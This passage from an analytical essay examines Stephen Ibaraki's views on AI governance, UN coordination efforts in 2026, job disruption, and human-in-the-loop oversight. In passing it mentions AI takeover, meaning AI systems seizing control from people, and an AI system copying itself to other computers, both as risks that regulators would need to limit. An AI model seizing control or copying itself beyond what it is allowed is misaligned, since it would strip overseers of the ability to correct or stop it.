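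The Millennium Project had already considered options closer to Ibaraki's in *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023). One was to base audits and licences on standards from the UN or from technical bodies such as ISO and IEEE. This would influence what customers bought, but it would need an international agreement that every country ratified. Another was to divide governance among the ITU and other existing agencies, which the Millennium Project thought likely but insufficient for AGI.

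Its chief executive, Jerome Glenn, later took a more gradual approach to the UN agency. In slides from about 2025, *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, he proposed a feasibility study for the agency, along with an observatory to give early warnings, a certification system and a framework convention. He still wanted countries to start work on national licensing. In a December 2024 interview with The Trajectory, *The Beginning of AGI Global Coordination*, Ibaraki discussed how countries might coordinate on AGI.

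### The UN's role in 2026

In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Bogdan-Martin said leaders from more than 160 countries took part, and the Estonian co-chair said there were nearly 4,000 participants. The ITU and UNESCO, the two agencies most prominent in Ibaraki's work, jointly ran the secretariat, and the AI for Good summit followed in the same week. This was far larger than anything the UN had convened on AI in 2017.

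The aims were modest. According to the United Nations transcript, the Estonian co-chair said they were to understand differences, find areas of agreement and collect good practice. An independent scientific panel of 40 experts also presented its first report, so that all countries would have the same evidence. Shared evidence does not guarantee action. The Millennium Project had noted in 2023 that a similar panel on climate change, together with treaties, had not produced a system for governing the climate.

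Guterres told the Dialogue that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems (the most advanced AI) and common methods to evaluate their risks. He also proposed a child safety pledge, under which companies would test any system that children can reach and accept independent oversight. Like Ibaraki's codes of conduct, the pledge relies on companies to sign up, but it gives them specific things to do. For example, a chatbot that detects a child in distress would have to stop and connect the child to a person who can help.

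Before the meeting, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had suggested that the Dialogue produce a roadmap with a shared framework for testing frontier AI. Four months after the meeting, at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres was still urging governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that countries could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

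The next day the UN chief told the Security Council that the companies that build AI must be held accountable. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people came to trust because governments held the makers to account. Accountability was also the first of Ibaraki's three principles. But a code of conduct doesn't give anyone the power that regulators in those industries have to ground an aircraft or keep a drug off the market.

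Guterres can ask for a framework, but governments have to agree to it. His term is nearly over, as the Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) noted, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

That successor may not have to persuade everyone. Nur Laiq argued in NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Governing the Machine* that the UN doesn't need all 193 member states to agree on everything, and can work with groups whose interests overlap. Like Ibaraki, she wanted to include the private sector, but only under strict rules on transparency and conflicts of interest, so that technology companies don't capture the institutions they work with. His proposals lack this condition. Such rules would presumably also apply to investors who advise UN programmes, as Ibaraki does.

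## How does Ibaraki weigh AI's risks, and did generative AI change his view?

Ibaraki has acknowledged serious risks from AI since at least 2017, but he expects the benefits to outweigh them. ChatGPT's release does not seem to have changed that judgement. Since then he has talked more about AGI and, according to one host, about the danger of AI taking over. He was still optimistic in March 2026.

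### Jobs

When the moderator at the October 2017 UN meeting asked the panel about the history of technological change, Ibaraki predicted a period of "disruption and chaos" for workers, followed by economic and social benefits in the long run, according to the United Nations press report. Jeffrey Schnapp of Harvard was less worried about employment. He said automation had caused panic throughout the history of industrialisation, and that the evidence so far pointed to more inequality rather than fewer jobs.

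According to ECOSOC's summary, the panel also argued for calm on the grounds that engineers design most robots for one task, whereas a human brain can do many. Generative AI weakens this argument, because the same model can translate a contract, write software and answer customers' questions. Ibaraki's forecast allowed for disruption from the start, so generative AI doesn't weaken it.

Ibaraki's forecast leaves out who would be worse off. For example, software could replace a 55-year-old translator, who might never earn a good wage again. If the economy were richer ten years later and younger people had new kinds of jobs, his prediction would still have come true.

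Delegates suggested taxing robot labour to encourage companies to keep human workers. Ibaraki replied to Zambia only by referring to other discussions, so it is unclear whether he supports such a tax. He recommended building skills, but that would help the translator only if retraining led to a job with similar pay.

Employment figures from 2026 can't show whether he was right, because he gave no date for the disruption and no estimate of how many jobs it would affect. Low unemployment could mean the disruption hadn't started, and a wave of layoffs could have another cause, such as a recession. His forecast would have been testable if he had named an occupation and a date, for example by predicting that half of paid translation work would disappear by 2026.

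### Bias, side effects and threats to humanity

Ibaraki proposed international standards and codes of conduct to address bias. He was less specific about unintended consequences, which he said all stakeholders must address. This doesn't make anyone in particular responsible. For example, if a city buys an AI traffic system that sends lorries past a school, the developer, the city and the haulage companies are all stakeholders, and each can expect one of the others to fix it.

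He seems to have brought up threats to humanity's existence himself. In his answer to Sierra Leone about robots' values, he added that global science associations and other reports had addressed these concerns as well as existential threats. In the press report, he doesn't name the associations or say how likely he thought such threats were.

His interest in catastrophe extended beyond AI. His CIPS profile lists a February 2018 invitation to the science and technology council of the Arch Mission Foundation, which sends libraries of human knowledge into space in case of a calamity on Earth.

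Two other people at the UN meeting took clearer positions on how urgently governments should act. Global Pulse's representative, who made the comparison with nuclear energy, wanted stronger governance, while David Hanson didn't want to wait for regulation. Hanson argued that automation uses resources efficiently and that wider access to technology would lower costs, which implies that waiting would delay these benefits.

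Hanson also expected engineers to solve the problem of bad values by giving machines abstract reasoning and an understanding of the consequences of their actions. He expected this to move AI towards "super benevolence". But a machine could understand that an action would hurt someone and still take it, as criminals do.

Ibaraki wanted rules, including rules on liability, as Global Pulse did, but like Hanson he didn't ask anyone to hold back a product until the rules existed. He called for more technology assessment, which usually means studying an invention's likely effects before it spreads. This would come close to what Global Pulse wanted if a regulator could block a product after a bad result, but otherwise developers could carry on as Hanson proposed. Neither UN account records which of these Ibaraki had in mind.

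### Four forms of life

At the meeting, Ibaraki forecast that AI could lead to four forms of life: classic, augmented, synthetic and artificial (CASAL). His reason was that AI is "increasingly replacing human cognition", according to ECOSOC's summary, or that it has already replaced it, according to the press report.

Neither account defines the four forms. "Classic" life presumably means people and other organisms as they are now, and "augmented" life would be people with technology built into their bodies, such as brain implants. "Synthetic" life probably means organisms that scientists design, and "artificial" life would be AI systems or robots that count as alive.

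If he was right, governments would have to decide whether an artificial being could own property or vote, and what to do if only rich people could afford to become augmented. South Africa's delegate came close to the second question by asking about the future of human beings and the unequal division of benefits. Ibaraki replied that robots and humans would coexist.

This suggests he didn't expect robots to replace people, but it gives little idea of how well people would live. Humans coexist with both pet cats and factory-farmed chickens, and the chickens have much worse lives. A fuller answer would have covered who makes the decisions when human and robot interests conflict.

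### The record after ChatGPT

CIPS reproduces an April 2023 profile of Ibaraki written for a Vancouver conference for wealthy investors. The profile describes AI for Good as promoting "top innovative business solutions such as generative AI" across all 17 SDGs. Its examples are BingAI, Microsoft Azure OpenAI and "GPT4-5", although OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The first two were Microsoft products, and the profile also advertises Ibaraki's 20 Microsoft awards and his work advising the company.

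Ibaraki was on the conference's organising committee, so he probably approved the biography. It has nothing about false answers, job losses or any other risk of generative AI. This suggests that he first treated generative AI as another tool for the goals he had advocated since 2016. However, conference biographies are meant to promote the speaker, so he may have seen risks that were left out.

His December 2024 interview with Daniel Faggella should be the best evidence of his later views. Faggella hosts The Trajectory, a series about AGI and what might come after humanity, and the two had 50 minutes to discuss global coordination. According to The Trajectory, the episodes on AGI governance cover four questions:

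- How important is AGI governance now, on a scale of 1 to 10?
- What should it attempt to do?
- What might it look like in practice?
- What should innovators and regulators do now?

The Trajectory's published description of the episode gives the topic but not Ibaraki's position. It lists his job titles and links to an essay on international AI governance and to the AI for Good website. It includes nothing on when he expects AGI, whether people could lose control of it, which institutions should govern it, or how they would enforce their rules.

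Descriptions of other episodes can be more informative. The Trajectory's *A Multi-Pronged Approach to Pre-AGI Coordination* summarises policy scholar Xue Lan's view that the UN can set frameworks among nations, while companies, safety institutes and industry associations also play critical roles.

Faggella's opinions are not evidence of Ibaraki's. Faggella expects AGI and the merger of people with machines to expand life "beyond humanity", and he asks his guests what would make a worthy successor to the human species. Ibaraki's four forms of life also include artificial beings, but in 2017 he expected humans and robots to coexist, which is different from one succeeding the other.

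Ibaraki gave more of his own views in talks to business audiences in 2025 and 2026, though the available accounts are mostly in his hosts' words. The main host is YPO, a network of chief executives whose impact advisory board he has chaired. YPO's *Approaching the AI Inflection Point* (2025) summarises a talk in which he said that autonomous weapons and "AI takeover" (AI systems seizing control from people) were risks to consider carefully. This is more specific than his 2017 remark about existential threats.

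In the same talk, he mentioned experts who warn that regulation is needed. YPO's summary lists them as "Vinod Khosla, Elias Susco, and Jeff Hinton". Khosla is a venture capitalist, and the other two are almost certainly the AI scientists Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. These mistakes make the summary an unreliable guide to Ibaraki's exact words. In the summary, he passes on other people's calls for regulation but makes none himself, much as he referred Sierra Leone's delegate to science associations eight years earlier.

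He also predicted a "double exponential" rate of innovation over the next five to ten years. In ordinary exponential growth, a number might double at each step (2, 4, 8, 16), while in double exponential growth it might square (2, 4, 16, 256). YPO's summary doesn't include a measure of innovation that has grown this way, so the phrase is probably best read as emphasis.

At YPO's Sydney conference in February 2026, Ibaraki moderated a panel on the difficulties companies face in moving AI "from pilot to production", according to YPO's *EDGE 2026 Day 1* (2026). In an interview for the event, YPO's *The Unicorn Myth Exposed* (2026), he rejected the idea of an AI bubble and argued that better chips, computing and applications were driving an acceleration. But investors can overpay for a technology that is improving quickly, as they did with internet companies in the late 1990s.

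In YPO's *AGI Might Be Already Here* (2026), Ibaraki argued that AGI is a spectrum people are already moving along, and that the definition of "general" shifts as systems improve. After weighing the risks, he concluded that several technologies together could bring greater abundance if leaders stay adaptive and informed.

This view complicates governance. Under the Millennium Project's licensing scheme, for example, regulators need to know which systems count as AGI. Without a clear line, they would have to limit particular abilities instead, such as a system's ability to design a dangerous virus or copy itself to other computers. They would also have to begin before everyone agreed that AGI had arrived. The advice in YPO's summary is for executives rather than governments: stay curious, run experiments and keep pace with change.

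### New words or new views?

Ibaraki was already using much of his recent vocabulary before ChatGPT was released. In ECOSOC's 2017 summary, he described AI as an "inflection point for humankind". In 2019, according to CIPS, he compared the changes under way to a "digital tsunami".

A notice for one of his talks in April 2020, during the pandemic, described a "historical inflection point for the planet" and said the next six months would determine the future of the world. A notice for another talk that August repeated the sentence, with the six-month period unchanged. His 2025 talk placed an inflection point within the following five years, which makes it hard for an audience to tell which of these predictions to act on.

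Ibaraki had also discussed AGI more than three years before ChatGPT. On 20 June 2019, he interviewed Takahashi, who told him her views on AGI and the future of AI (Takahashi, 2019). By 2024, Ibaraki was the one being interviewed about AGI and how the world should govern it.

His view that AGI is a spectrum may be new, since his earlier statements on record don't include it. He was already optimistic in 2017, when he expected chaos and then benefits. In 2026 he expected abundance if leaders adapt.

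Ibaraki may have become firmer about human control. His February 2021 article on responsible leadership included it among more than a dozen items, in no order of priority. In 2026, IEEE TEMS Radio, the podcast of an engineering society on whose board he sits, released *From Frontier Tech to Real-World Impact*. Its topics include "human in the loop as the irreducible governance floor". A human in the loop is a person who checks an AI system's decisions or can stop them. If the phrase reflects Ibaraki's view, he now treats human control as the minimum that every system must meet.

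That would be a real change, but it would be hard to combine with the speed he recommends. The podcast also covers why chief executives should plan in 90-day windows and aim for tenfold innovation. According to a podcast title listed by CIPS in May 2020, he was then recommending ten-month cycles. As companies speed up, people have less time to check each decision. An employee who has to approve 1,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, which is rarely enough to find a mistake.

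Ibaraki tells listeners to watch 11 technologies before 2028, including the autonomous AI scientist. Much of its value would come from running experiments without waiting for a person, so a workable rule would have to specify which steps need approval. For instance, a laboratory might let the AI test millions of molecules in a computer simulation but require a chemist's permission before it makes one.
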